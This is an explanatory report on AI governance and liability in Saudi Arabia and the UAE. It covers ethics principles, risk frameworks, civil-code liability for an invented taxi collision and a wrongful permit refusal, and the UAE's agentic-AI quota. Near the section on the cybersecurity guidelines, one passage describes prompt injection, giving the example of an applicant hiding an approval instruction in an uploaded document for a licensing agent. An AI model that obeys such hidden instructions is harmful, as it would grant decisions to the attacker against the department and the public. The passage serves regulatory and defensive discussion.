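# AI governance in the Gulf states: autonomous systems and accountability

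## Who sets AI rules in the Gulf states, and what accountability means

The Gulf Cooperation Council, a regional bloc founded in 1981, has six member monarchies: Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Qatar, Bahrain, Kuwait and Oman. Unlike the European Union, the bloc cannot pass laws on artificial intelligence (AI) that apply directly in every member state, so each government writes its own rules. Those rules increasingly have to deal with autonomous systems, meaning machines or programs that choose and carry out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include driverless taxis and AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to plan and complete multi-step tasks, drawing on other software and data. Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement plans to make AI agents part of its workforce. In *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*, Essaid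 (2026) describes a partnership with the American company OpenAI that should shorten some government procedures from days to minutes.

When an autonomous system injures someone or wrongly turns someone down, who is accountable depends a good deal on the kind of rule that applies. Gulf governments use at least six kinds, including one that is not binding.

### How Gulf states make law

| Form | Who issues it | Whom it binds |
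|---|---|---|
| Royal decree (Saudi Arabia, Oman) | The king or sultan | Everyone in the country, ministries included |
| Federal law or federal decree-law (UAE) | The president, with the cabinet | Everyone in the seven emirates, though civil and commercial laws stop at the border of the financial free zones |
| Cabinet resolution | The cabinet | Ministries, and whoever falls under the law that the resolution fills in |
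| Emirate law (UAE) | The ruler of one emirate | People, companies and local departments in that emirate |
| Free-zone regulation (UAE) | The zone's own authority | Companies that register or operate in the zone |
| Non-binding guidance | A ministry or state authority | Nobody, unless an enforceable law picks it up |

Saudi Arabia's Law of the Council of Ministers requires a royal decree to issue or amend a law (Article 20, Saudi Ministry of Foreign Affairs translation). The Shura Council, whose members the king appoints, can study draft laws, propose changes and discuss ministries' annual reports, according to Saudipedia's *What Is the Relationship Between the Shura Council and the Basic Law*. It cannot pass or block a law. The enactment formula in the Bureau of Experts at the Council of Ministers' *Law of Civil Procedures* (2017) reflects this advisory role, with the late King Abdullah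 issuing the law "upon perusal of" a Shura Council resolution.

The UAE's ordinary legislative process looks more parliamentary. According to u.ae's *Issuing federal laws and decrees*, the cabinet drafts a bill and submits it to the Federal National Council, which may pass, amend or reject it; the president then approves the bill and the Supreme Council, made up of the rulers of the seven emirates, ratifies it. The president and the Supreme Council can override a rejection under Article 110 of the constitution. Either can send the bill back, and if the Federal National Council still refuses, the president can promulgate the law once the Supreme Council has ratified it. *FNC election gives the public a voice in future change*, an opinion article in The National, called the council "a government advisory body without actual legislative powers".

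When a matter is urgent and the Supreme Council is between sessions, the president and the cabinet may also take a shorter route and issue a decree-law, which has the same force as any other law. The country's new civil code, the United Arab Emirates' *Federal Decree by Law No. (25) of 2025* (2025), is a decree-law. Its preamble mentions the justice minister's proposal and the cabinet's approval but not the Federal National Council. The urgency requirement seems to be interpreted loosely, since the code took effect eight months after the president signed it.

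Oman's sultan set the rules for the Council of Oman, the country's assembly, through Royal Decree 7/2021, which replaced earlier decrees on the council with a new law (Decree, 2021). Kuwait was long the exception in the region because its elected National Assembly could block bills and question ministers. In May 2024, the emir dissolved the assembly and suspended parts of the constitution.

The lower forms of law matter more for AI than their rank suggests, because a statute can stall without the cabinet resolutions that supply its working detail. The UAE passed its Personal Data Protection Law (the UAE PDPL) in 2021. In June 2026, the law firm Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026) found that the implementing regulations had still not appeared and that no authority had a clear mandate to enforce the law against private companies. Meanwhile,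 the data protection commissioners of the two financial free zones, the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC) and Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM), were issuing decisions and imposing sanctions. Those two zones have their own civil and commercial law, while a company in an ordinary free zone stays under the federal civil code, as the tax journal ITR explains. Individual emirates' rules on licensing and supervision also remain in force under the new code, according to UAE Legislation's *The UAE Government Issues a Federal Decree Law* (2026).

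Saudi Arabia has published a lot on AI, most of it guidance. *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, a survey by the law firm CMS, lists seven national guidelines and frameworks and no AI-specific statute. The frameworks come from the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA), which both promotes and supervises AI, and they are binding only if an enforceable law backs them. Meenagh, Koroleva and Tucker (2024) point out in *Artificial Intelligence Law* that SDAIA's ethics principles carry no penalties of their own, but that conduct which departs from them may also breach the kingdom's data protection law, which does carry penalties.

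### Why "state-led" is a fair description

In the Gulf states, the same government tends to write the AI strategy, own or fund the main AI companies, buy their products and supervise their use.

Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN is the clearest case. The Public Investment Fund (PIF), the sovereign wealth fund chaired by Crown Prince and Prime Minister Mohammed bin Salman, launched the company in May 2025 to build data centres, cloud services and AI models, including the Arabic language model ALLaM. In November 2026, PIF and Aramco, the state-controlled oil company, closed a deal that leaves PIF with 51% of HUMAIN and Aramco with 49%. Abdel Azim (2026) reported in *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* that Aramco is contributing about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, plus computing and digital assets. The two owners expect HUMAIN to sell to the public and private sectors,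 and Aramco intends to be a customer itself.

State-owned oil companies play a similar role in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Bloomberg's *Middle East's AI Champions Are Drawing Firepower From Oil Giants* (2025) described Aramco and the Abu Dhabi National Oil Company (ADNOC) as stepping up work with their countries' national AI champions. A year later, ADNOC signed a multi-year agreement with OpenAI and the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 to deploy agents on OpenAI's Frontier platform (Stanciuc, 2026, *ADNOC signs deal with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI agents*). Much of the technology in these state-led efforts comes from foreign companies, so one of the parties who may have to explain a failure is in another country.

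The UAE's new Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data reports to the cabinet, which also sets the AI strategy. Morgan Lewis regard the combination of policy, standards and compliance in one body as a strength, because it was unclear which of the earlier agencies enforced what. Victims and companies now at least know which body to approach. But the arrangement also means that the supervisor, the customer and the shareholder can all answer to the same few people, which gives the supervisor less reason to be strict with the other two. Ownership charts alone cannot show how often this softens enforcement.

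### Four questions about accountability

Accountability is a named party's duty to explain a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. For an autonomous system it comes down to four questions:

1. Who is named as responsible? A rule that makes "all stakeholders" responsible gives a victim nobody in particular to write to.
2. Who checks the system before use? This could be a licensing authority, an outside auditor, or only the company that wants to sell it.
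3. Who investigates and punishes afterwards? An investigator needs access to the system's records and some independence from the party that ran it.
4. Who compensates the victim?

Accountability includes explaining why a machine failed, penalizing the company responsible, and compensating the injured person, and any of these can happen without the others. An insurer may pay the injured person in full without anyone finding out why the machine failed, and a regulator may fine the company heavily while the injured person gets nothing. Liability is the legal duty to pay compensation for harm, so it covers only the third part.

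### Two invented mishaps

A driverless taxi turns at a city junction after dark and hits a woman who has the right of way on a pedestrian crossing, breaking her leg. A local fleet company owns the car, runs the service and holds the transport authority's permit. A foreign developer built the driving software and updates it remotely. The car's log shows that the software classified the woman as a stationary object until a second before the impact. A fleet company employee, watching several cars from a control room, had the means to stop this one but received no warning.

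In the refused-permit case, a resident asks a government licensing department for permission to open a small café. The department's AI agent pulls records from other government databases, confuses the resident with someone of a similar name who has unpaid fines, and sends a refusal four minutes later. No official has read the application. Correcting the mistake takes the resident two months, while rent is due on the empty premises. The department is the deployer, the body under whose authority the agent acts. A state-owned technology company is the operator and runs the agent from day to day. A foreign AI company built the underlying model.

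### What the civil codes provide by default

If no special rule on autonomous systems applies, both victims must rely on the general law of harmful acts in the civil code. In Saudi Arabia that is the Civil Transactions Law of 2023, which the investment ministry publishes in English as MISA's *Civil Transactions Law* (2025). In the UAE, according to ATB Legal's *New UAE Civil Code* (2026), a new code replaced the 1985 one on 1 June 2026, cutting the number of articles from 1,528 to 1,422 and renumbering them throughout. Article numbers in older commentary will therefore usually lead to the wrong provision. The new code is not retroactive, so a collision in May 2026 would still fall under the old one.

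Article 120 of the Saudi law requires compensation for harm caused by a *fault*, while under Article 246 of the UAE code an *act* that causes harm is enough. Article 247 requires compensation for direct harm without any condition, but for harm "by causation", roughly indirect harm, only if the person transgressed, acted intentionally, "or the act led to the harm". In the English translation, that last alternative is so broad that it almost removes the condition, and the courts will have to decide what it excludes.

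The rules on things in a person's custody are more useful for the taxi collision. In Saudi law, Articles 132 and 134 cover things that need special care to prevent harm, and they make the custodian liable unless the harm had a cause beyond the custodian's control. The custodian is whoever has actual authority over the thing, and the law presumes that this is the owner. Articles 268 and 271 of the UAE code are similar, but they expressly cover "mechanical machinery", and their exception is for harm that "cannot be prevented". A car is machinery, and it should not be hard to persuade a Saudi judge that a driverless car needs special care. The fleet company owns and controls the taxi, so the injured woman does not have to prove that anyone was careless. This is a form of strict liability, subject to the exceptions above.

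The fleet company's best argument is that a foreign developer wrote the software that misread the scene, and both codes (Article 125 in Saudi Arabia, Article 249 in the UAE) release a person from liability where a third party caused the harm. But the fleet company chose the software and put it on the road, and it is odd to treat the part that steers the car as external to the car. The better reading is probably that the fleet company, as custodian, pays the victim and then seeks to recover the money from the developer. The codes do not settle this, though, and a court might also find that a developer who can change the car's behaviour remotely shares custody of it.

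If both companies are liable, the woman is better placed in Saudi Arabia, where Article 127 makes them jointly and severally liable. She can collect the whole sum from the local company and leave it to recover the foreign company's share. Under Article 253 of the UAE code, each company pays according to its share unless the court orders otherwise. However, she may be awarded more in the UAE. Saudi Arabia leaves compensation for bodily harm to the Sharia rules on injury and death, which include *diya*, or blood money. UAE courts can now award further damages on top of blood money where it does not cover the victim's full material and moral loss. According to UAE Legislation, this change corrects problems judges had met in practice.

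The codes fit the refused permit much less well. Neither chapter on harmful acts mentions software, and it is unsettled whether an AI agent counts as a "thing". Both codes also make a superior liable for subordinates (Article 129 in Saudi Arabia, Article 266 in the UAE), but these rules cover only human subordinates. A Saudi claimant would need to show that a person was at fault, for example by letting the agent send refusals that no official had read, or by failing to test how it handled similar names. The claim would go to the administrative courts because the defendant is a government department. In the UAE, the resident could argue that the refusal was a harmful act by the department, which would not require proof of fault, and the department would reply that any harm was indirect. Under either code, an official who followed a superior's binding order will often escape liability if they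 had reasonable grounds to think the order was lawful and carried it out with due care.

Claimants in both countries can recover lost rent and lost profit if these follow naturally from the harmful act. They have three years to bring a claim from the day they learn of both the harm and who is responsible for it, with an outer limit of ten years in Saudi Arabia and fifteen in the UAE. The starting point could matter a lot to people who receive a refusal without knowing that a program wrote it. The taxi company and the department cannot use a contract to exclude liability for a harmful act, because such agreements are void under Article 173 of the Saudi law and Article 257 of the UAE code.

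## Saudi Arabia's AI ethics principles and the authority behind them

Saudi Arabia has no AI statute, but it has a series of documents from the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), which King Salman established by royal order in 2019. SDAIA answers to the prime minister, who since 2022 has been Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman. He also chairs the majority owner of the AI company HUMAIN.

SDAIA has three agencies. According to DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia’s New Digital Economy* (2026), a survey by an advisory firm, the National Data Management Office handles rules and governance, the National Information Center runs national data infrastructure, and the National Center for AI promotes research and deployment. SDAIA also leads the national AI strategy, whose targets for 2030 include about $20 billion of investment in data and AI, 300 start-ups and a place among the world's top 15 AI nations. SDAIA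 can still supervise strictly, but doing so may slow its progress toward these growth targets. If a faulty government system runs on the National Information Center's infrastructure, SDAIA could also have to investigate its own work.

SDAIA's regulatory powers come from Cabinet Resolution 292 of December 2019. The resolution lets it set policies, standards and controls for data and AI, circulate them to public and private bodies, and monitor compliance "in accordance with the relevant statutory provisions".

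### The AI Ethics Principles

SDAIA opened a consultation on a first draft in September 2022, during the Global AI Summit in Riyadh, according to Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia announces AI Ethics Principles for public consultation* (2022). The final text followed a year later, but sources number it differently. The law firm Baker McKenzie's note *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority reveals AI Ethics Principles 2.0* counts it as the second version, Meenagh and colleagues call it Version 1.0, and the cover of the Arabic edition, SDAIA's *مبادئ أخلاقيات الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2023), has "first edition, September 2023". They all appear to mean the September 2023 text.

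The seven principles apply to public, private and non-profit bodies, and to individuals, that develop or adopt AI. SDAIA specifies controls for them across a four-stage lifecycle: planning and design, data preparation, building and performance measurement, and deployment and monitoring. The table gives one control for each principle.

| Principle | Example of a control | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity and fairness | Decide in advance at what point a result counts as unfair | Planning |
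| Privacy and security | Assess the impact before processing personal data | Planning |
| Humanity | Check regularly that results respect human rights and Saudi social and cultural values | Deployment |
| Social and environmental benefits | Keep assessing social, cultural, economic and environmental effects | Deployment |
| Reliability and safety | Provide human oversight where a decision is irreversible or concerns the preservation of life | Building |
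| Transparency and explainability | Before buying from an outside supplier, make sure all documentation is accessible | Building |
| Accountability and responsibility | Hold the technical staff who build and validate a model responsible for their choices | Building |

Some of the guidance is more concrete than ethics documents usually are. The reliability principle includes a warning that self-driving vehicles may endanger lives if they fail to recognise people as living beings. Something similar happens in the taxi collision, where the software mistook the woman for a stationary object. Developers must also check how a system behaves in unexpected situations. The same principle rules out using AI for social scoring or large-scale surveillance, although SDAIA itself runs crowd monitoring for the pilgrimage.

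SDAIA sorts systems into four risk tiers:

- **Little or no risk.** Spam filters are the example. There are no restrictions, though SDAIA recommends following the principles.
- **Limited risk.** The principles apply. The examples are technical programs related to "function, development and performance", a description loose enough to cover a lot of office software.
- **High risk.** Systems that pose high risks to fundamental human rights must undergo conformity assessments beforehand and afterwards, and must also meet any relevant legal requirements.
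- **Unacceptable risk.** SDAIA does not permit systems that threaten people's safety, livelihoods and rights in an unacceptable way, for example through social scoring, the exploitation of children, or distortion of behaviour that is likely to cause physical or psychological harm.

The text prohibits the systems in the last tier, then says they must also comply with the principles and the relevant law. The second statement looks like a leftover from the description of the tier above.

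The final version added the tiers, a registration scheme and badges, according to Lexis Middle East's *Final Version of Artificial Intelligence Principles Approved*. SDAIA also removed a waiver from the 2022 version that would have let developers build a non-compliant system if they showed good cause, such as public health, saving lives or the vital interests of the kingdom. According to a commentary published by GCC BDI, an institute for company directors in the Gulf, the removal suggests that SDAIA regards ethics as fundamental. Government bodies can also no longer claim the waiver for systems they consider vital to the state.

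#### Who answers under the principles

Under the accountability principle, the designers, developers, owners and assessors of AI systems bear "ethical responsibility" for decisions and actions that may lead to risks and negative effects for individuals and communities. SDAIA defines an owner as any person or organisation that manages, applies or uses an AI system for particular aims, so an owner need not be the legal owner. The principle also requires the people who design, develop and run a system to be named and contactable by stakeholders.

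Baker McKenzie's English version describes these parties as "ethically responsible and liable", but the Arabic has no equivalent of "liable". The difference matters to anyone seeking compensation. A duty to be named and reachable helps a victim find out whom to contact, but a claim for money still has to come from the civil code or another law.

Four roles inside an adopting body share the work:

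1. The head of the body or its data management officer approves the ethics plan and the annual ethics report, and deals with problems that the compliance officer raises.
2. The compliance officer develops the ethics strategy and oversees compliance. In a public body, this person reports directly to the data management officer.
3. The AI officer drafts the ethics plan, trains staff and keeps channels open for feedback.
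4. The system assessor audits the development, use and purchase of AI systems.

The assessor comes closest to an independent check, but SDAIA does not require the assessor to come from outside the department being audited. It defines an assessor as any person or organisation that audits AI systems, so a department could appoint one of its own employees.

The annexes contain a checklist of 75 questions, 28 of them for the planning stage. The questions include whether there is a strategy for stopping a system that goes wrong, whether people know when they are talking to a chatbot, and whether there is a mechanism to compensate for harm. A body can answer "no" to the last of these and still use the system, because the document does not make deployment depend on the answers.

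### Can SDAIA enforce the principles?

Lawyers have given different answers on whether the principles are binding. Morrison Foerster, an American law firm, describes SDAIA as the "regulatory, supervisory, and enforcement authority" for them. An earlier survey, *AI Watch Global Regulatory Tracker* on the legal news site JD Supra, found no Saudi AI regulations with "the force of law". A GCC BDI commentary found the principles' scope obligatory in some places and optional in others.

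There is a reasonable case that Saudi Arabia's AI ethics principles bind everyone. SDAIA defines an adopting body as one that *must* comply, prohibits a whole tier of systems, and lists monitoring compliance among its own tasks. Someone who read only the definitions and the tiers would probably conclude that the principles are binding.

Under the principles' chapter on compliance, SDAIA measures compliance through optional registration. It looks at a body's progress on the checklist, the results of internal or external assessments, its targets and any badges it already holds. SDAIA may then help the body review its reports, which are also optional, and may make recommendations. Bodies that do well may receive an "incentive badge" reflecting how mature their practices are. The principles set no fines for bodies that do badly, give SDAIA no power to order a system withdrawn, and include no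 procedure for an injured person to complain to SDAIA.

The provision of Resolution 292 on which SDAIA relies covers monitoring, "in accordance with the relevant statutory provisions", so a penalty would need a basis in another law. The Saudi PDPL is the obvious candidate where personal data is involved. SDAIA can therefore supervise compliance with the principles, but it cannot punish a breach of the principles alone. The JD Supra survey gives the better reading on enforcement specifically.

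Government departments may feel more pressure to follow the principles than this suggests, because SDAIA answers to the prime minister and few ministries would want to explain to his office why they ignored its guidance. But this pressure is hard to see from outside, and a resident whose permit was wrongly refused cannot use it to challenge the decision.

### The instruments of 2026

The Council of Ministers named 2026 the "Year of Artificial Intelligence", and several new documents followed. DGA Group lists their status as of July. *Responsible AI Policy* (2026), an entry in the policy database of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gives the status of the first document as of September.

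| Instrument | Status | Whom or what it covers | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI Policy | Draft; consultation from 3 April to 3 May | Government, companies, non-profits and individuals | None while it is a draft; enforcement depends on later rules |
| National AI Risk Management Framework | Final; launched on 14 July | Government and private organisations | No penalty of its own |
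| AI-First Policy | Draft; consultation until 28 July | Mainly government bodies | None while it is a draft |
| AI Cybersecurity Guidelines | Draft; consultation until 5 August | Design, development and deployment of AI, including agents | None; the guidelines are non-binding |

#### The draft Responsible AI Policy

This document could change the most. Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority opened consultation* (2026) describes a duty on developers to build in privacy, transparency and safety from the design stage. Developers would also have to embed watermarks, according to the tracker's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority closes consultation* (2026). Entities that use AI would need internal governance structures, and operators of AI services would have a separate duty concerning personal data.

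DGA Group's summary also lists registration requirements for AI systems and obligations on audit and assurance. Both would address weaknesses in the 2023 principles, which make registration optional and allow the assessor to be an employee. How much they help will depend on the final wording, particularly whether the auditor must be independent and whether anyone outside government can see the register.

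On 8 September 2026, the OECD still listed the policy as "proposed or under development". According to its entry, the policy is binding, but an enforceable framework is expected to come later, through supporting regulations, standards and compliance mechanisms. Even after adoption, organisations could therefore have duties before anyone has the means to penalise them for breaches. The UAE PDPL has been in much the same position since 2021.

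#### The National AI Risk Management Framework

SDAIA launched this framework on 14 July 2026 as a "national reference" for government and private bodies, according to Arab News' *Kingdom launches framework for responsible AI adoption* (2026). The most detailed English account is Gowling WLG's *What Saudi Arabia's AI risk management framework means for organisations*, which dates the framework's publication to April. The framework is guidance on how an organisation should describe its system, identify what could go wrong, score each risk, decide what to do about it and keep monitoring.

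The score is the product of two ratings:

*risk level = likelihood × impact*

Likelihood runs from 1 to 4: rare (less than a 1% chance per year), unlikely (1–10%), likely (10–50%) and near-certain (50% or more). Impact also has four levels: low, medium, high and catastrophic. A score of 1–2 is a low risk, 3–6 medium, 8–12 high, and 16 catastrophic.

Because the framework multiplies likelihood by impact, it can give potentially catastrophic events a surprisingly low rating. It reserves "catastrophic" impact for the worst cases, such as threats to public safety, the loss of basic rights or large leaks of sensitive data. An event of this kind with a 40% chance of happening in a given year scores 3 × 4 = 12, which is only "high". If the chance is just under 1%, it scores 1 × 4 = 4, which is "medium", the same as a trivial nuisance that is almost certain to occur. Organisations can set stricter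 limits for themselves, and they should probably check the impact rating separately before relying on the combined rating.

The framework also includes a worked example in which a government agency uses a language model to help staff draft memos, meeting summaries and internal reports. The model works only with non-sensitive information, and a person reviews everything it produces. Gowling WLG counts eight risks in this example, all with a final rating of medium. This is a sensible place for a cautious department to start, but the example omits the hardest part of using agents, deciding when a program may act without that review.

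Each safeguard must also have an owner, a timeline and measures of success, so there should be a record of who was responsible for preventing a particular failure. An organisation may transfer some of its risk to suppliers or insurers, but it keeps its own governance duties. A department that buys an AI agent from a technology company, for example, must still supervise the agent.

Nobody can fine an organisation merely for ignoring this framework, but it could still matter in court. Where a claimant has to prove fault, a judge might well consider whether a careful organisation would have followed the national method. Gowling WLG expect the framework's accountability principles to influence future decisions on enforcement and liability. That forecast is plausible because courts need some idea of what careful use of AI looks like, and this is the most detailed account SDAIA has given.

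#### The AI-First Policy and the cybersecurity guidelines

The draft AI-First Policy would make AI the default consideration in public services and government operations. It also encourages human oversight, data protection and the skills to run AI properly. DGA Group describe the combined approach as "both acceleration and control", but the control is currently weaker. A ministry that adopts AI slowly may have to justify the delay against a national priority. The guidance on careful adoption carries no penalties, so a ministry that ignores it could be penalised only if it also broke another law.

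The cybersecurity guidelines come from a different body, the National Cybersecurity Authority (NCA). NCA's *Draft of AI Cybersecurity Guidelines* (2026) defines "agentic AI" and "AI agent" separately. SDAIA's 2023 principles define neither term, and describe an AI system as models and algorithms that analyse data, predict events or make decisions easier. An agent that sends out a refusal goes further, because it makes the decision itself. The principles cover automated decisions elsewhere, so agents are within their scope, but SDAIA clearly wrote the definitions with an earlier generation of software in mind.

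The draft also defines "prompt injection", an attack that gets a model to follow instructions hidden in the material it reads. Applicants write much of what a licensing agent reads, so one could hide a line in an uploaded document telling the agent to approve the application. In its call for comments, NCA (2026) named four main areas: governance, defence, resilience and third-party cybersecurity. The last is useful where a department relies on a model built abroad.

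The draft Global AI Hub Law, on which the government consulted in April 2025, would let foreign entities host data in Saudi Arabia under their own countries' laws, an arrangement known as a "data embassy". According to CMS, the draft has not become law and, despite its name, contains no regulatory framework for AI.

### A licensing agent under the Saudi rules

If the department in the refused-permit case were Saudi and wanted to follow everything SDAIA has published, it would first have to choose a risk tier. The principles describe high risk only as risk to fundamental human rights and don't list high-risk uses. A refused café permit affects a person's livelihood, but the department could argue that it doesn't put fundamental human rights at risk, classify the agent as limited-risk without outside approval, and skip the conformity assessments.

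If the department still chooses the high-risk tier, it must have the agent assessed before and after deployment, although the principles name no assessor and set no pass mark. The AI officer writes a plan, and the head of the department approves it. During planning, the team should work out how to stop the agent if it misbehaves. During data preparation, the team should test whether the records are accurate and suitable for the purpose, and these tests ought to reveal that the agent confuses people with similar names. Before signing the contract, the department should also confirm that it can get the documentation from the state-owned operator and the foreign developer.

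It is less clear whether an official would have to read the refusal before it goes out. The reliability principle requires human oversight for irreversible decisions, but the department would reply that it can reverse a refusal, as it eventually did. The accountability principle requires human oversight throughout the lifecycle but lets the department decide how much autonomy the system gets. A department could send refusals automatically, check a sample each week and argue that it had complied.

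The risk framework would at least require the department to record the problem. In a busy office, a wrongful refusal because of mistaken identity is near-certain over a year, so its likelihood is 4. If the department rates the impact as medium, the score is 8 and the risk is high. If it rates the impact as low because applicants can apply again, the score is 4 and the risk is medium. The department does the scoring, although a resident paying rent on empty premises would probably rate the impact as medium.

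The principles give the resident some help after the refusal. People affected by a system should be able to ask its owner or developer for an explanation, and there should be a process for recording and resolving complaints. The compliance officer can also report the error to the department's head, who may resolve it, delegate it or, if necessary, escalate it to SDAIA. But the head also approved the plan under which the agent went into service and could be embarrassed by the error, which may affect whether SDAIA learns of it through this channel.

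### When developer and operator blame each other

In September 2026, SDAIA said that an intelligent system bears no legal responsibility when harm occurs, and that responsibility stays with the developer and the entity operating the system, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Moving from Adopting AI Standards to Shaping Them* (2026). On the same day, SDAIA's president, Abdullah Alghamdi, warned of the risks of giving consequential decisions to AI without adequate oversight. He added that the aim was not to slow innovation, Al-Eqtisadiah's *السعودية تحذر من مخاطر تسارع الذكاء الاصطناعي دون حوكمة* (2026) reported.

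Under the statement, neither a company nor a ministry can claim that no one is responsible because its agent acted on its own. This goes beyond the 2023 principles, which refer only to ethical responsibility. But it is a regulator's statement to a newspaper, and a judge would still have to decide the case under the civil code. More importantly, it names two parties without specifying which is held responsible first or how they should divide the cost.

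In the taxi collision, this may not hurt the victim much, because the civil code should let her collect the full amount from the fleet company as the car's custodian. The two companies can then argue about the log and their contract without involving her.

The fleet company's defence is that a third party, the developer, caused the harm. SDAIA's statement that responsibility stays with the operator counts somewhat against this defence, since it would be odd to hold the operator responsible and then release it because of the software it was operating. A judge could find that argument persuasive but would not be bound by it.

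The refused permit is a much harder case, and the first difficulty is the wording. "The entity operating it" could mean the department that uses the agent to make its decisions, or the state-owned company that runs it day to day. "Developer" could mean the foreign company that built the model, or whoever turned the model into a licensing agent. The definitions in SDAIA's AI Ethics Principles do not narrow this down, because an owner is anyone who manages, applies or uses a system, and a developer is anyone who develops one. SDAIA's formula could therefore fit three or four organisations.

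The model company could argue that it supplied a general tool and never saw the municipal records. The operator could say that it ran the agent as the department specified, and the department could say that it relied on a specialist supplier. Unlike the injured pedestrian, the resident probably has to prove that at least one of the three was at fault, and those three hold most of the evidence. Joint liability helps only after a court has found more than one party responsible.

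Better records would make these arguments easier to resolve. If the department had followed the risk framework, it would have a file naming the owner of each safeguard, including the one against mistaken identity, though the resident might need a court order to see it. The draft Responsible AI Policy could also help, because it gives developers and operators separate duties, and a breach of those duties would be evidence of who was at fault.

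It would be simpler for the resident if the body that issued the decision had to answer for it first. The department could then try to recover the money from its suppliers, using contracts and technical records that the resident does not have. Under this rule, the department might pay for a defect that only the foreign developer could have found, and the developer might have less reason to be careful if the money proved difficult to recover. That objection is fair, but the department, unlike the resident, chose the supplier and could have negotiated for access, testing and an indemnity before it let the agent send its first refusal.

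## The UAE's plan to run half of federal government with AI agents

Saudi Arabia's draft policy asks ministries to consider AI first, while the United Arab Emirates has given its federal ministries a quota. On 23 April 2026, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister and ruler of Dubai, announced that half of federal government sectors, services and operations would move to agentic AI within two years. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* quotes him describing the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making". The federal government, which has about 80,000 employees, consists of the ministries and authorities that serve all seven emirates. The quota does not apply to each emirate's own departments.

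### From announcement to platform

In May, officials unveiled four agents for procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE launches strategic track for federal Agentic AI project* (2026). The newsletter does not specify what each agent may do alone. This matters most to taxpayers, because an agent that sends out assessments is much more worrying than one that suggests which files an auditor should open. Other agents were also in use. Aletihad's *UAE leadership's vision positions country as world's leading government in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of cabinet affairs, said in a speech on 20 May that his ministry already ran about 140 agentic assistants.

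Two days before that speech, the Cabinet had approved a list of services to convert first, grouped into services for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public. It also told every ministry and federal entity to form a team for the work, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. On 14 June, Sheikh Mohammed approved the new AI and Data Authority. That month, 50 federal entities began 90-day "sprints" to build their own agents, according to Middle East AI News. The Indian magazine The Week reports that more than 50 entities have taken part in implementation workshops.

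Much of the programme's rulebook came out in August. On 9 August, more than 100 officials attended a workshop that opened its "strategic track", under which ministries will use AI for policy-making and forecasting as well as for routine services. On 12 August the National Committee for the Agentic AI Project, which runs the programme, issued operating rules and an introductory guide, according to the Arabic edition of Aletihad. A guide to designing services followed on 21 August, about three months after the first four agents were introduced.

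In September, a ministerial council reviewed the results of the first phase, in which ministries surveyed their services, operations and tasks and submitted projects for launch. Aletihad's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase* (2026) also mentions plans for a laboratory to test agents in public services. The Cabinet also approved an "AI Advisor" to support its own decisions and speed up the study of projects, according to *UAE Cabinet adopts AI Advisor System to support decision-making*, a report from the Dubai radio station TAG 91.1.

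On 25 November, seven months after the prime minister set the target, the Cabinet approved a strategy for reaching it. It also approved a shared platform, FedAI, and a public assistant, Mira. From March 2027, people will be able to ask Mira for federal services in their own words, and the Cabinet has instructed all federal entities to connect their services to it, according to Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026).

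#### How FedAI works

FedAI lets federal bodies build and run agents without each buying a separate system. Officials enter through a single gateway, where they can look up approved suppliers, existing solutions and technical requirements, according to Al Bayan's *حمدان بن محمد* (2026). The platform also hosts open models (models anyone may download and run) on nationally controlled infrastructure. The government presents this as an alternative to its staff using online tools without regulation.

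On 27 November the government named the first 17 partners. The local ones include G42 and its affiliates Presight and Core42, the telecom operators Etisalat and du, and Moro Hub, which belongs to Dubai's state utility. The foreign ones include Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Oracle, IBM and the Canadian model developer Cohere. OpenAI, which works with Abu Dhabi's government, is not among the 17.

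Local hosting affects who can explain a failure. A department that rents a model from a foreign company has a contract and can ask the company what went wrong. With a locally hosted open model, the licence usually disclaims liability and the developer cannot see what the agent did. The government keeps access to the logs, which should help an investigator, but the department and whoever runs the platform must do more of the explaining.

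### What counts as half

Officials have described the 50% target in several ways since April.

| Date in 2026 | What should reach 50% |
|---|---|
| 23 April | Government sectors, services and operations |
| 18 May | "At least" half of federal services and operations |
| 20 May | Institutional operations and government services, as two separate goals |
| 10 August | Operations, services and tasks |
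| 25 November | Operations, services and procedures |

The August wording comes from the state news agency's account in Webindia123's *UAE advances integration of agentic AI across Federal Government* (2026). None of these announcements explains how to calculate the 50%, and the method could change the result a great deal. Suppose a ministry offers ten services, and work permit renewals account for 90% of all applications. If the ministry converts the five smallest services, it reaches 50% of services, but agents handle at most about 6% of applications. If it converts only work permit renewals, it reaches 10% of services, but agents handle 90% of applications.

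It is also unclear what a ministry must do to convert a service. In April the government wanted autonomous execution. The November strategy, as Gulf News reports it, requires models "supported by" agentic AI. An agent that drafts a letter for an official to sign would meet the November requirement but would hardly count as autonomous execution. If the looser wording prevails, a ministry could meet its quota while officials still make every decision that affects an applicant. That would be good for oversight but would make the headline figure much less impressive.

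In the first phase, the government surveyed services, operations and tasks across the ministries, so it presumably has a list of items to count. If it published that list, marking each item an agent now handles and noting what the agent is allowed to do, outsiders could check the figure in April 2028.

The strategy's other targets raise similar problems. The Cabinet wants to train all 80,000 federal employees, keep at least 90% of agentic models and systems on secure government infrastructure, cut the time for government operations by at least half, and improve the quality and accuracy of outputs by 90%. In his May speech, Al Gergawi set higher goals for the strategic track, which is meant to make complex decisions ten times faster and improve their accuracy and quality by 100%.

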